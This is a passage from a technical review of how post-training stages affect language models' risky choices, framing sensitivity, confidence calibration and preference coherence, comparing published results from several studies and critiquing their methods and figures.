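*Mind the (DH) Gap!* tested newer models on three pairs of gambles. The $5,000 pair has the largest difference in average payoff. Another pair offers a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96, which are worth 33 and 32.64 on average. The last pair offers a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4.

Each pair appeared as gains and as losses, which made six questions with stated odds. The researchers also wrote versions that replaced the odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option, so the model had to infer the odds. They used four random histories of each length for each of the six questions, which added 48 questions. They asked all 54 with the options in both orders and with three instructions (answer only, one sentence of explanation, or a brief mathematical explanation), which made 324 versions per model. They repeated each version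 ten times at temperature 1.

The models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason before answering, behaved almost like an agent that maximises average payoff, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations below 0.5. Option order barely affected the reasoning models. Switching between gains and losses, or changing the instructions, also affected them far less than it did the conversational models. The reasoning models were also somewhat more decisive, so their consistency doesn't come from indifference.

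Both groups chose less like the payoff-maximiser when they saw histories instead of odds. This "description–history gap", which gives the paper its name, was much larger for the conversational models. Asking for a one-sentence explanation generally made choices more rational, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of the gain. The instruction was to give the choice "plus" the explanation, so a conversational model may have given its answer letter before doing any calculation. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate responses that began with the choice from those that began with the explanation.

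They also report, with some surprise, that a pool of 360 people was closer to the reasoning models than to the conversational ones on frame and order consistency. The frame result has two possible explanations, because people who play safe with gains and gamble with losses get a perfect frame score, and so does a group whose choices split evenly. The fitted choices for people were close to random in the loss version with stated odds, which supports the second explanation. People were also much less decisive than the models.

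Ge and colleagues attribute the split between models mainly to training for mathematical reasoning. Comparisons of paired models support this; for instance, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B behaved like the reasoning group, while the general Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not. But all three pairs of gambles have a right answer for anyone who wants the highest average payoff, and a model that can calculate averages will find it regardless of the order or instruction. Stable choices on these questions may therefore reflect better arithmetic rather than more stable preferences.

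### Olmo 3 stage by stage

The 20 models include every post-trained Olmo 3 7B checkpoint in both main branches. For these, Ge and colleagues report how well a simple formula from prospect theory predicts the choices. It values an amount x at x^σ, adjusts each probability with a parameter γ, and calculates a total value u for each option. The probability of choosing x over y is then

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

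where a larger β means more decisive choices, with separate values of β for gains and losses. The table shows the correlation between predicted and observed choice rates, with the mean squared error in brackets.

| Checkpoint | Stated odds | Payoff histories |
|---|---|---|
| Think-SFT | 1.00 (0.001) | 0.61 (0.097) |
| Think-DPO | 1.00 (0.000) | 0.96 (0.015) |
| Think (after RL) | 1.00 (0.001) | 1.00 (0.001) |
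| Instruct-SFT | 0.80 (0.029) | 0.35 (0.021) |
| Instruct-DPO | 0.82 (0.030) | 0.37 (0.020) |
| Instruct (after RL) | 0.73 (0.041) | 0.44 (0.020) |

The formula does not include option order or the requested explanation, so with stated odds it makes only six different predictions, two for each pair, one as gains and one as losses. A correlation of 1.00 therefore means that order and explanation hardly affected the choices, but they evidently did affect them in the Instruct branch.

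Ge and colleagues see no systematic effect of DPO or RL in these results. They hypothesize that the initial SFT stage is the main source of the difference between the two branches. The stated-odds column is consistent with DPO and RL adding little, but the Think branch had already reached the ceiling in that column after SFT, so DPO and RL could not have improved its score.

With payoff histories, the 7B Think model's correlation rose from 0.61 after SFT to 0.96 after DPO and 1.00 after RL, while its error fell from 0.097 to 0.001. Random variation in ten answers could account for an error of at most 0.025, so chance alone doesn't explain the poor fit after SFT. This suggests that DPO made a large difference to the 7B model, although the 32B version already reached a correlation of 0.95 after SFT.

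Some of this rise could be sharpening. The fitted β for gains went from 22 after SFT to 1,000 after DPO, the highest value the researchers allowed. But sharpening doesn't change majority choices, so it would reduce the error to almost zero only if nearly all of the SFT model's majority choices already agreed with the formula. Counting the majority choices that agree with the formula at each checkpoint would show how much of the improvement came from changes in preference.

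The hypothesis about SFT has another difficulty, because Instruct-SFT started from the Think-SFT checkpoint. Instruct-SFT fits the formula less well than Think-SFT does, at 0.80 against 1.00 with stated odds and 0.35 against 0.61 with histories. If SFT created the difference, it did so mainly by removing a regularity that the model already had.

The loss may reflect less reasoning. Instruct-SFT trains the model to answer without a reasoning trace, and a model that doesn't work out the averages has to guess. Closing the Think models' reasoning block, or letting the Instruct models calculate before they name a letter, would test this. Until someone does, we can't use the table to separate a change in what the models prefer from a change in how much they compute.

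In the histories column, Instruct-SFT fits better than Think-SFT by one measure, with a much lower error, but worse by another, with a lower correlation. Its fitted β is only 1.4 for gains and 0.01 for losses, so the formula predicts choices that are close to random, with probabilities near one half. These predictions are rarely far off when the observed rates are also near one half, but they vary little, which leaves little to correlate with the observed rates.

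These results have several limits:

- Three pairs of gambles are too few to represent choices under risk in general, let alone preferences about other subjects.
- The study has no base checkpoint, so it can't show what Think-SFT added to the base model.
- The fitted values of σ and γ are unreliable. When a model is almost fully decisive, many combinations predict the same choices. For GPT-5.1, the paper's main results give σ as 0.87, but its 95% interval runs from 1.28 to 1.35 and so excludes the estimate itself. The difference between 1.33 for Olmo 3 Think and 0.88 for Instruct is therefore not evidence of different attitudes to risk.
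- The intervals for these parameters assume about 20 valid answers per condition, whereas the description of the method gives ten repeats. If ten is right, the intervals are too narrow.
- Answers could be at most 1,024 tokens long, and the choice rates use only valid answers. Ettinger and colleagues report that SFT and DPO had already trained the 7B Think model to write reasoning traces of up to 32,000 tokens. If the checkpoints differed in how often they finished within the limit, that could look like a difference in their choices.

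### The same outcomes in different words

A strict framing test changes only the description of the options. In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand ran one in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, using 11,519 choices by six models that answered without reasoning. In one scenario, a disease threatens 600 people. In the gain version, the safe programme saves 200 for certain, and the risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. In the loss version, the safe programme is described as one under which 400 people will die for certain. Similar scenarios involved a reserve fund, storm damage to equipment and a wildfire.

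The researchers also varied how much a model could read before choosing. The model either got no cards or could open up to two, three or four of seven cards with details such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows the framing gap, which is how many percentage points more often a model chose the safe option when the wording was about gains than when it was about losses.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
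|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

With no cards, all six models made the safe choice far less often under loss wording. Having cards usually shrank the gap, but the whole 95% interval was within 10 points of zero in only two of the 18 combinations of model and card limit. GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger with four cards than with none.

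The gaps may have shrunk for reasons other than the models becoming less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards count against the risky option, and once the models had cards, they chose the safe option at least 96% of the time under gain wording. Those choices had little room to become safer, so a push toward safety could mainly change the loss-worded choices and shrink the gap even if wording mattered as much as before. The prompt format also changed between no cards and two cards. A comparison of checkpoints could have the same problem, because a training stage that made a model cautious in every frame would appear to remove its framing effect.

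The gap also depended heavily on the exact wording. Without cards, it varied by 7 to 50 points across the original wording and two paraphrases, depending on the model. With cards, most of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the disease scenario. Excluding that scenario reduced the gap to at most 1 point for GPT-4.1 and at most 3 points for GPT-4o. The scenario closely resembles a famous problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, so the models may have learned the usual human answers from their training data.

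Another possibility is that the two versions differ slightly in meaning. "200 people are saved" doesn't state what happens to the other 400, while the loss version states that they die. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) cites experiments by David Mandel in which the human framing effect in the original problem largely disappeared once researchers accounted for how people read such numbers. A reader who takes "200" to mean "at least 200" can prefer the safe option only under gain wording without being inconsistent.

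Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models because Ge and colleagues had found that such models were largely insensitive to whether outcomes were framed as gains or losses. But in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found framing effects in two models that reason before answering, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights, and worded each decision in two ways. For example, one version gave an 80% chance of success and the other a 20% chance of not succeeding. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain. The wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases overall, 33.4% for GPT-5 and 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

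Only 0.63% of cases were direct reversals between yes and no. In the most common change, a model was uncertain under gain wording and advised against the action under loss wording. A forced choice would have turned each uncertain answer into a yes or a no, and could have shown many reversals or hardly any, depending on which answer the model gave when uncertain. In a smaller test on three models, Zhang and colleagues also found that putting the probability into a standard form reduced changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%. This suggests that much of the effect came from how the models processed the probability statement rather than a stable difference in how they value gains and losses.

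Payne found large differences in reasoning models too. In one scenario, a coach chooses between a cautious, a balanced and an all-out strategy with two minutes left in a championship game. The game is tied in the gain version, and the coach's team is 15 points behind in the loss version. On a risk scale from 0 to 2, OpenAI's o3 scored 1.64 points higher in the loss version. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.80 points higher without extended reasoning and 1.68 with it, so reasoning made little difference. But taking more risks when far behind late in a game is ordinary good strategy, and the two versions differ more in the situation than in how it is described. When Payne gave o3 and GPT-4o purely mathematical versions of such choices, the effect disappeared, which is consistent with Ge and colleagues' finding that reasoning models were stable on numerical gambles.

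Supposedly equivalent wordings can also change what a model expects others to do. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, tested 82 models on a vote in which everyone who picks A survives, while those who pick B die if too few others pick it. The models picked B 4.3% of the time when the prompt began by saying that A is safe, and 68.8% of the time when it described what happens under each possible majority. The second version never states that people who pick A always survive, so a model has to infer it. Also, if everyone reads the same version, wording that draws more people to B makes B safer, so switching to B could be a reasonable response to the wording rather than an inconsistency.

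None of these studies measures how framing sensitivity changes from one training stage to the next. A test of the Olmo 3 checkpoints would need wordings that state the same facts, including what happens to everyone under each option. It should repeat each wording several times so that the difference between frames can be compared with the model's ordinary variation on a single wording. Running it both with an "uncertain" option and as a forced choice would show whether a training stage changed what the model advises or only how willing it is to commit to an answer.

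## Measuring calibration after each stage

Calibration tests compare a model's confidence with its accuracy, whereas framing tests compare its answers with one another. Calibration tests can therefore detect when a training stage makes a model more confident without making it right more often. Most of the studies below find that post-training has done this. But the results depend on how the researchers measured confidence, and the usual measure of calibration can improve while the model becomes more overconfident.

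### Expected calibration error in a small example

Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions. It gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 90%, and 45 of them (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 with an average confidence of 60%, and 26 of them (65%) are right. With these two bins, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

0.6 × |0.90 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.65| = 0.11.

If the researcher puts all 100 answers in one bin, the overconfident and underconfident answers partly cancel, and the ECE falls to 0.07. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different ECEs if they use different bins.

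A low ECE also doesn't mean that the confidence is useful. Imagine two models that are each right 70% of the time. The uniform model reports 70% for every answer. The graded model reports 90% for half its answers and 50% for the rest, and is right at exactly those rates. Both have an ECE of zero, but only the graded model can warn a user about a doubtful answer. Two other scores show the difference:

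- The Brier score is the average of (p − c)², where p is the confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The uniform model scores 0.21 and the graded model 0.17.
- AUROC is the AUC from the value-ladder study applied to right and wrong answers, so it measures how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one (ties count as half). The uniform model scores 0.50 and the graded model 0.74.

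Sharpening can raise the AUC of a model's choices, but it doesn't change the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones if the confidence scores stay in the same order. A comparison of checkpoints therefore needs AUROC alongside ECE or the Brier score.

### Tokens, samples and stated percentages

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, from how often repeated answers agree, or from a percentage the model writes. Suppose a model reasons ten times about which of two cities, A or B, is larger, and chooses A six times and B four times. After each chain of reasoning, it gives the letter it chose a probability of 99% and writes that it is 95% sure. Its confidence is 99%, 60% or 95%, depending on the method.

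A training stage can change one of these without changing the others. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements of confidence, or the reverse, and that users see only the text. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of calibration in a Qwen3-8B model after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Token probabilities gave an ECE of 0.248 and an AUROC of 0.749. Stated percentages gave 0.372 and 0.532, so they barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

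### Why text prediction and reward lead to different confidence

The loss in pretraining and SFT is lowest for honest probabilities, which makes it a proper scoring rule. If an answer is right with probability q and the model gives it probability p, the expected loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

The derivative is zero at p = q, so any other probability costs more.

RLHF maximises something else. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, write its objective as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting checkpoint π_ref, which measures how far the probabilities have moved. At the optimum, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be equal for every answer y, because otherwise shifting a little probability between two answers would raise the total. It follows that

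π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The log-odds of answer A over answer B therefore grow by the difference in their rewards divided by β.

Suppose a calibrated checkpoint gives answer A 80% and answer B 20% on a certain kind of question, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. On average A earns 0.8 and B earns 0.2, so training adds 0.6/β to the log-odds of A over B. If β is about 0.22, this triples the log-odds, which raises the odds from 4 to 64 and the model's confidence in A to 98.5%. But A is still right only 80% of the time, so the ECE on these questions rises from 0 to 0.185. The expected log loss also worsens, from 0.50 to 0.85, even though the expected reward of a sampled answer improves from 0.68 to 0.79.

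A smaller β makes the effect stronger, and many RLVR runs have no KL penalty. The argument assumes that the model can't learn which of these questions have B as the answer. It often can learn this for the training questions, and its high confidence on them is then justified, but its calibration gets worse on new questions.

DPO's loss on a pair of answers keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so if all judgments of the pair agree, no finite gap minimizes the loss. Huang and colleagues give this as the reason DPO makes models overconfident about facts they don't know.

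Dividing the tripled log-odds by 3, which is temperature scaling with a temperature of 3, would restore the original 80%. This works perfectly only if all log-odds have grown by the same factor, and in the example they haven't. With the same β, the factor would be 3.3 for a question where the checkpoint started at 60% and 2.4 for one where it started at 95%.

The first well-known results fit this pattern. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that an RLHF model was miscalibrated and that a single temperature adjustment largely corrected it. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) plotted calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, before and after post-training. The ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074. Developers have mostly stopped publishing such plots. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine newer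 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results.

### Confident errors in Tülu 3 and Zephyr

Huang and colleagues asked each public checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B and Zephyr their 22,267 factual questions. They called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. The table gives their counts of confident errors, along with two columns of percentages derived from their published rates.

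| Checkpoint | Confident answers, as a share of all | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 7% | 4% | 63 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 14% | 8% | 258 |
| Tülu 3 DPO | 24% | 12% | 621 |
| Tülu 3 final (RLVR) | 28% | 13% | 852 |
| Mistral 7B base | 14% | 6% | 186 |
| Zephyr SFT | 0.4% | 14% | 13 |
| Zephyr DPO | 18% | 17% | 655 |

The final Tülu 3 model made more than 13 times as many confident errors as its base model. Much of that increase came from the model answering more questions confidently, including many it got right. The share of confident answers that were wrong measures calibration better, and it roughly tripled. At 95% confidence or more, a calibrated model should be wrong at most 5% of the time. The Llama base model meets that standard, but every later checkpoint misses it, each by more than the one before. SFT and DPO each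 added about four percentage points to the share of confident answers that were wrong, and RLVR added about two.

Zephyr's results are harder to interpret because its SFT checkpoint answered in sentences of about ten tokens. It made only 13 confident errors, but uncertainty over ordinary words pulled its average probability below 95%. Huang and colleagues argue that the model still became more certain, because the entropy of its first token (how widely the model spreads its probability) fell from 3.15 to 1.98. But a sentence often starts with a word like "The", so that drop may reflect a consistent style of answering. Checkpoints in the Tülu 3 lineage are easier to compare because their answers stayed at about three tokens throughout.

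The rise at SFT can occur even though SFT uses log loss, because log loss rewards well-calibrated confidence only on the training answers. A model that memorises those answers can reach a low loss and still be overconfident on new questions.

The prompt format may also explain part of the rise. In three other model families, Huang and colleagues tested the post-trained model with and without its chat template:

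| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat template | Post-trained, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that the change in weights accounts for most of the extra confident errors, but their counts don't support this for every model. Removing the template eliminated about half of the extra errors in Mistral, two thirds in Qwen3 and 85% in Llama 3. The plain-text prompt also lacked the instruction and the two worked examples that the base models received. The step from base to SFT is therefore the least certain part of the Tülu 3 results.

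The direction of the trend is more trustworthy than its size, because the paper reports some of its numbers inconsistently. It gives three different totals for the confident errors of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on these questions (63, 38 and 23), and one table shows an increase in accuracy after post-training while another shows a decrease.

### SFT, DPO and RL from the same starting point

Published lineages change the data and the training method at the same time. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) kept the data fixed. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same seven tasks for 1,600 steps each, one with SFT, one with DPO and one with GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR. For multiple-choice tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. For written answers, it was the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether its answer was correct.

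| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT was clearly the best for calibration. Xie and colleagues also conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but ECE improved under both, and only DPO lowered AUROC. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. That can't explain the results when the models answered TriviaQA's trivia questions without reference documents. Accuracy barely moved under GRPO and fell by a point under DPO, yet ECE dropped from 0.255 to 0.191 under GRPO and 0.172 under DPO. A likelier reason is that the training data included questions about whether the model's own answers were right, so all three methods rewarded good self-assessment, which ordinary RLVR doesn't do.

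Ma and colleagues studied a more typical run, using GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics with its reasoning mode off. Average confidence on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 in their plot. Over five benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Higher accuracy can hide overconfidence by lowering ECE, so they also report a "positive calibration error", which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

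These figures are inconsistent. The positive error is 0.362 and the ECE is 0.248, but by the published formula the positive error is one part of the ECE sum and can't exceed it. An average confidence of 0.98 with an accuracy of 42.5% on AIME 2024 would mean an ECE of at least 0.55, but the results table gives 0.370. The plot and the table probably use different measures of confidence. The drop in AUROC from 0.796 to 0.749 is firmer evidence that this run made confidence less informative, because it doesn't depend on bins or on a gain in accuracy.

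### Why plain RLVR has nothing calibrated to reinforce

RL makes some of the model's own samples more likely, so it could improve calibration if some samples were already well calibrated and the reward favoured them. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues looked for such samples in Qwen3 chat models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, 2026). They drew 64 reasoned answers to each question in two training sets. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the answers, the model assigned its final label a probability above 0.99, whether or not the label was right.

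They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that had led to a different answer on another question. The model switched to that answer at least 92% of the time, and still gave it a probability close to 1. The final token evidently copies the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability reflects how clear that conclusion was and is weak evidence of whether it is true.

Finding calibrated samples wouldn't have been enough, however. Plain RLVR gives a correct answer the same reward whether it is stated with 70% or 99% confidence, so it doesn't favor the better-calibrated sample.

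Yaldiz and colleagues also trained these models on 500 examples per task. On content moderation, the 4B model's ECE fell from 24.3 percentage points to 11.0 after GRPO. This large apparent improvement left its ECE equal to its error rate, which was also 11.0%. ECE roughly equals the error rate when confidence is always close to 100%, and the two were within 2.4 points of each other in all 12 of the study's GRPO results.

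SFT reduced the same model's ECE to 5.3. That comparison isn't quite fair to GRPO, because the SFT models answered immediately and the GRPO models reasoned before answering. Measuring agreement among repeated answers would avoid this problem.

### Repairs after preference training

The easiest way to repair calibration is more SFT. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned four preference-trained models on the correct letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions and compared this with temperature scaling. In each cell of the table below, the first ECE is for new questions from the same benchmarks, and the second is for a different benchmark, ARC-Challenge.

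| Model | Before repair | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |

Fine-tuning improved calibration more than temperature scaling did on familiar benchmarks. On the new benchmark, temperature scaling worked about as well as fine-tuning for Tülu 3 and better for Vicuna, but it did little for OLMo 2. Accuracy rose slightly after fine-tuning in all four models. In a comparison of chat quality, GPT-4 chose the fine-tuned model's answers over the original's 62% of the time for OLMo 2 but only 46% for Vicuna. A version of fine-tuning that also trained on the text of the questions raised Tülu 3's accuracy from 62% to 83% but left its ECE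 at 0.090.

Xiao and colleagues chose these models because they were badly calibrated, and left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was already decent. Their results therefore show that the damage can be repaired, but not how common it is.

Huang and colleagues changed DPO itself by capping the gap between chosen and rejected answers. The cap mainly limits the harm from training for too long. In Mistral 7B, it made almost no difference after one pass through the data, with 1,591 confident errors against 1,630 for standard DPO. After eight passes, there were 1,559 with the cap and 2,409 with standard DPO. ECE kept rising even with the cap, from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten.

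### Paying the model to be honest

RL can also reward calibration directly. Suppose a model states confidence p and receives a reward of c − (p − c)², where c is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward is highest at p = q, where it equals q². Since q² grows with q, the model can't gain by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right but whose correctness is easier to predict. If the reward were only the calibration term, −(p − c)², the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

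*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards of this type, using the same data, algorithm and starting checkpoint for each. The models state their confidence as a number. Each cell gives results on held-out mathematics problems, first for the 7B model and then for the 30B model.

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.208 / 0.137 | 0.644 / 0.609 | 76.1% / 75.1% |
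| Plain RLVR | 0.211 / 0.162 | 0.502 / 0.528 | 78.9% / 83.3% |
| RLCR: calibration reward after the answer | 0.092 / 0.029 | 0.753 / 0.807 | 78.6% / 82.6% |
| CoCA-lite: calibration reward before reasoning | 0.070 / 0.023 | 0.681 / 0.508 | 80.1% / 82.8% |
| CALIBER: both | 0.028 / 0.022 | 0.806 / 0.797 | 78.0% / 81.7% |

Plain RLVR hardly changed the 7B model's ECE but reduced its AUROC to chance, so its stated confidence no longer indicated which answers were right. The 30B CoCA-lite model has an excellent ECE of 0.023, but its confidence is nearly constant, so it doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

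CALIBER trains a model to state its confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. The reward compares the first statement with the model's success rate over a group of attempts at the same problem, and the second with whether that answer was right. Accuracy was lower than with plain RLVR, by 0.9 points in the 7B model and 1.6 in the 30B model. Finlay and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint using the same problems on which they report results, so all of these figures make the methods look somewhat better than they are.

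The gains carry over only partly to other subjects. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that both models answered correctly about 5% of the time, CALIBER's ECE was 0.296 and 0.399 for the two models. This is still far better than plain RLVR, whose 30B version was about 99% confident on average.

Researchers disagree about how much a calibration reward lowers accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR scored 56.5% on their benchmarks, against 60.4% for plain GRPO, and they give a proof that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model. However, they treat accuracy as fixed when deriving how to reduce calibration error, although raising accuracy would also reduce it. In the CALIBER experiments, RLCR lowered accuracy on mathematics, the training subject, by less than one point. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the 30B model got 42.8% right after RLCR and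 59.9% after plain RLVR. Testing only on the training subject can therefore miss a large loss of accuracy on other subjects.

Ma and colleagues' own solution is to apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning and the answer, and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. This gave an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128.

Yaldiz and colleagues instead added a loss on the final answer token that trains the model toward certainty when the answer is right and toward equal probabilities for all the options when it is wrong. On CommonsenseQA, this lowered ECE by 4 to 8 percentage points compared with plain GRPO, but also reduced accuracy by up to 2.7 points. Even a model that minimizes this loss is overconfident. With K options and a probability q of being right, the confidence that minimizes the loss is q + (1 − q)/K. For a yes-or-no question that the model gets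 right 80% of the time, that is 90%.

### SFT as a last stage

Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through RL, so Xie and colleagues' SFT result also tests whether SFT can repair calibration after RL. The effect on accuracy depended on which answers the model was trained on. Fine-tuning on the original solutions to the GSM8K mathematics problems cut accuracy on them from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions raised it from 92.5% to 94.6%.

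The repaired confidence was also more useful for deciding when to look up information. Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the original model's lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, because its confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1. The repaired model's rate rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the repaired model looked up documents for 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain it would have got by doing so for all of them.

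### The stage or the objective

The CALIBER comparison gives the clearest evidence on whether RL itself destroys calibration. With the same algorithm, data and starting checkpoint, stated confidence became uninformative under a right-or-wrong reward and much more accurate when the reward included a proper scoring rule. The loss of calibration therefore comes from the reward, which developers can change, rather than from RL itself.

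The objective alone can't explain how SFT affects calibration. Log loss was associated with better calibration in Xie and colleagues' experiment but with more confident errors in Tülu 3. Xie and colleagues trained and tested on the same tasks, including questions about the model's own accuracy, whereas Tülu 3 was trained on a broad mixture and tested on obscure trivia. A proper loss such as log loss seems to protect calibration only when the training data resemble the test questions.

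All of the controlled experiments also started from already post-trained models. Only the Tülu 3 and Zephyr results follow calibration from a base model onward, and in both the prompt format changes between the base model and the SFT checkpoint. Running the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint on the base model's prompt, including its worked examples, would show how much of the early loss in calibration comes from training rather than the change in format. The same run could help estimate how much each stage multiplies the log-odds on factual questions. A stage that scales up those log-odds has probably done the same for preferences, which can reduce cycles in sampled choices without changing the preference ranking.

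## Separating the effect of a training stage from the effect of model size

Most claims that language models become more coherent are based on comparisons between finished models, in which the stronger ones make more consistent choices. But the stronger models usually differ from the weaker ones in size, age and post-training at once, so a trend across them can't measure the effect of a training stage and doesn't cleanly measure the effect of size.

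### Coherence rises with exam scores

The best-known version of the claim comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They assembled 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked each model which of two it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. For most experiments, they presented each pair in both orders, sampled ten answers per prompt and fitted a Thurstonian model to the results.

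Several measures improved as a model's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam benchmark, went up:

- The chance that sampled choices among three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. Random choices would give 25%.
- The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately.
- Utilities came closer to the expected-utility property, which requires a gamble to be worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. For example, a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing should have a utility halfway between those of $100 and $0. The same trend appeared when the model had to supply the odds itself, as with the winner of the 2028 US presidential election. There, the error had a correlation of −0.68 with MMLU score.
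- On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

Average confidence also rose with MMLU score, so part of the fall in cycles may come from sharpening, without any change in the underlying rankings. Utility fit is less affected by this, because Mazeika and colleagues scored it on the majority choice for each pair. The gambles also test skill with probabilities. A weak model could rank the plain outcomes consistently and still misjudge the value of a 50% chance of one.

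The paper describes these results as effects of "scale", but most of its plots have MMLU score on the horizontal axis, not the number of parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published parameter counts for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the models in the study, so a plot against size could not have included them.

### Every model had already been through post-training

The main text gives the number of models as 23, but an appendix lists 33 that the researchers used for most experiments. All 33 are chat models, not base models. Five are commercial assistants, and the other 28 are open models with "Chat", "Instruct" or "it" (for instruction-tuned) in their names.

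Very different training histories could therefore produce the same trend. In this invented example, a small chat model scores 0.70 on some measure of coherence and a large one scores 0.95. Each row is consistent with those two scores.

| What happened | Small base | Small chat | Large base | Large chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models gain coherence in pretraining | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
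| Post-training adds coherence, mostly to large models | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Post-training reduces coherence at both sizes | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

A study of chat models covers only the second and fourth columns of numbers. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models have more similar utilities, which they suggest is due to overlapping pretraining data. That may be right, but testing it would require base models.

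The paper contains one before-and-after comparison at a fixed size. Mazeika and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reproduce the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly on 10,196 forced choices. On held-out questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of open-ended questions on which it named its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. So the training changed what the model preferred without making it act on its preferences more often. They don't report how the training affected cycles or utility fit.

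### The trend in tasks that models had to perform

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether the trend also holds when a choice has consequences. They gave 20 models from ten providers pairs of questions or work tasks, and each model had to name its choice and then carry it out. One experiment used 200 questions in ten categories, 180 of them from the website Quora and 20 written to match what models write about when they can choose the topic. Another used 180 tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. The researchers cut the GDPval answers off after 300 tokens to save money, but the models weren't told this before they chose.

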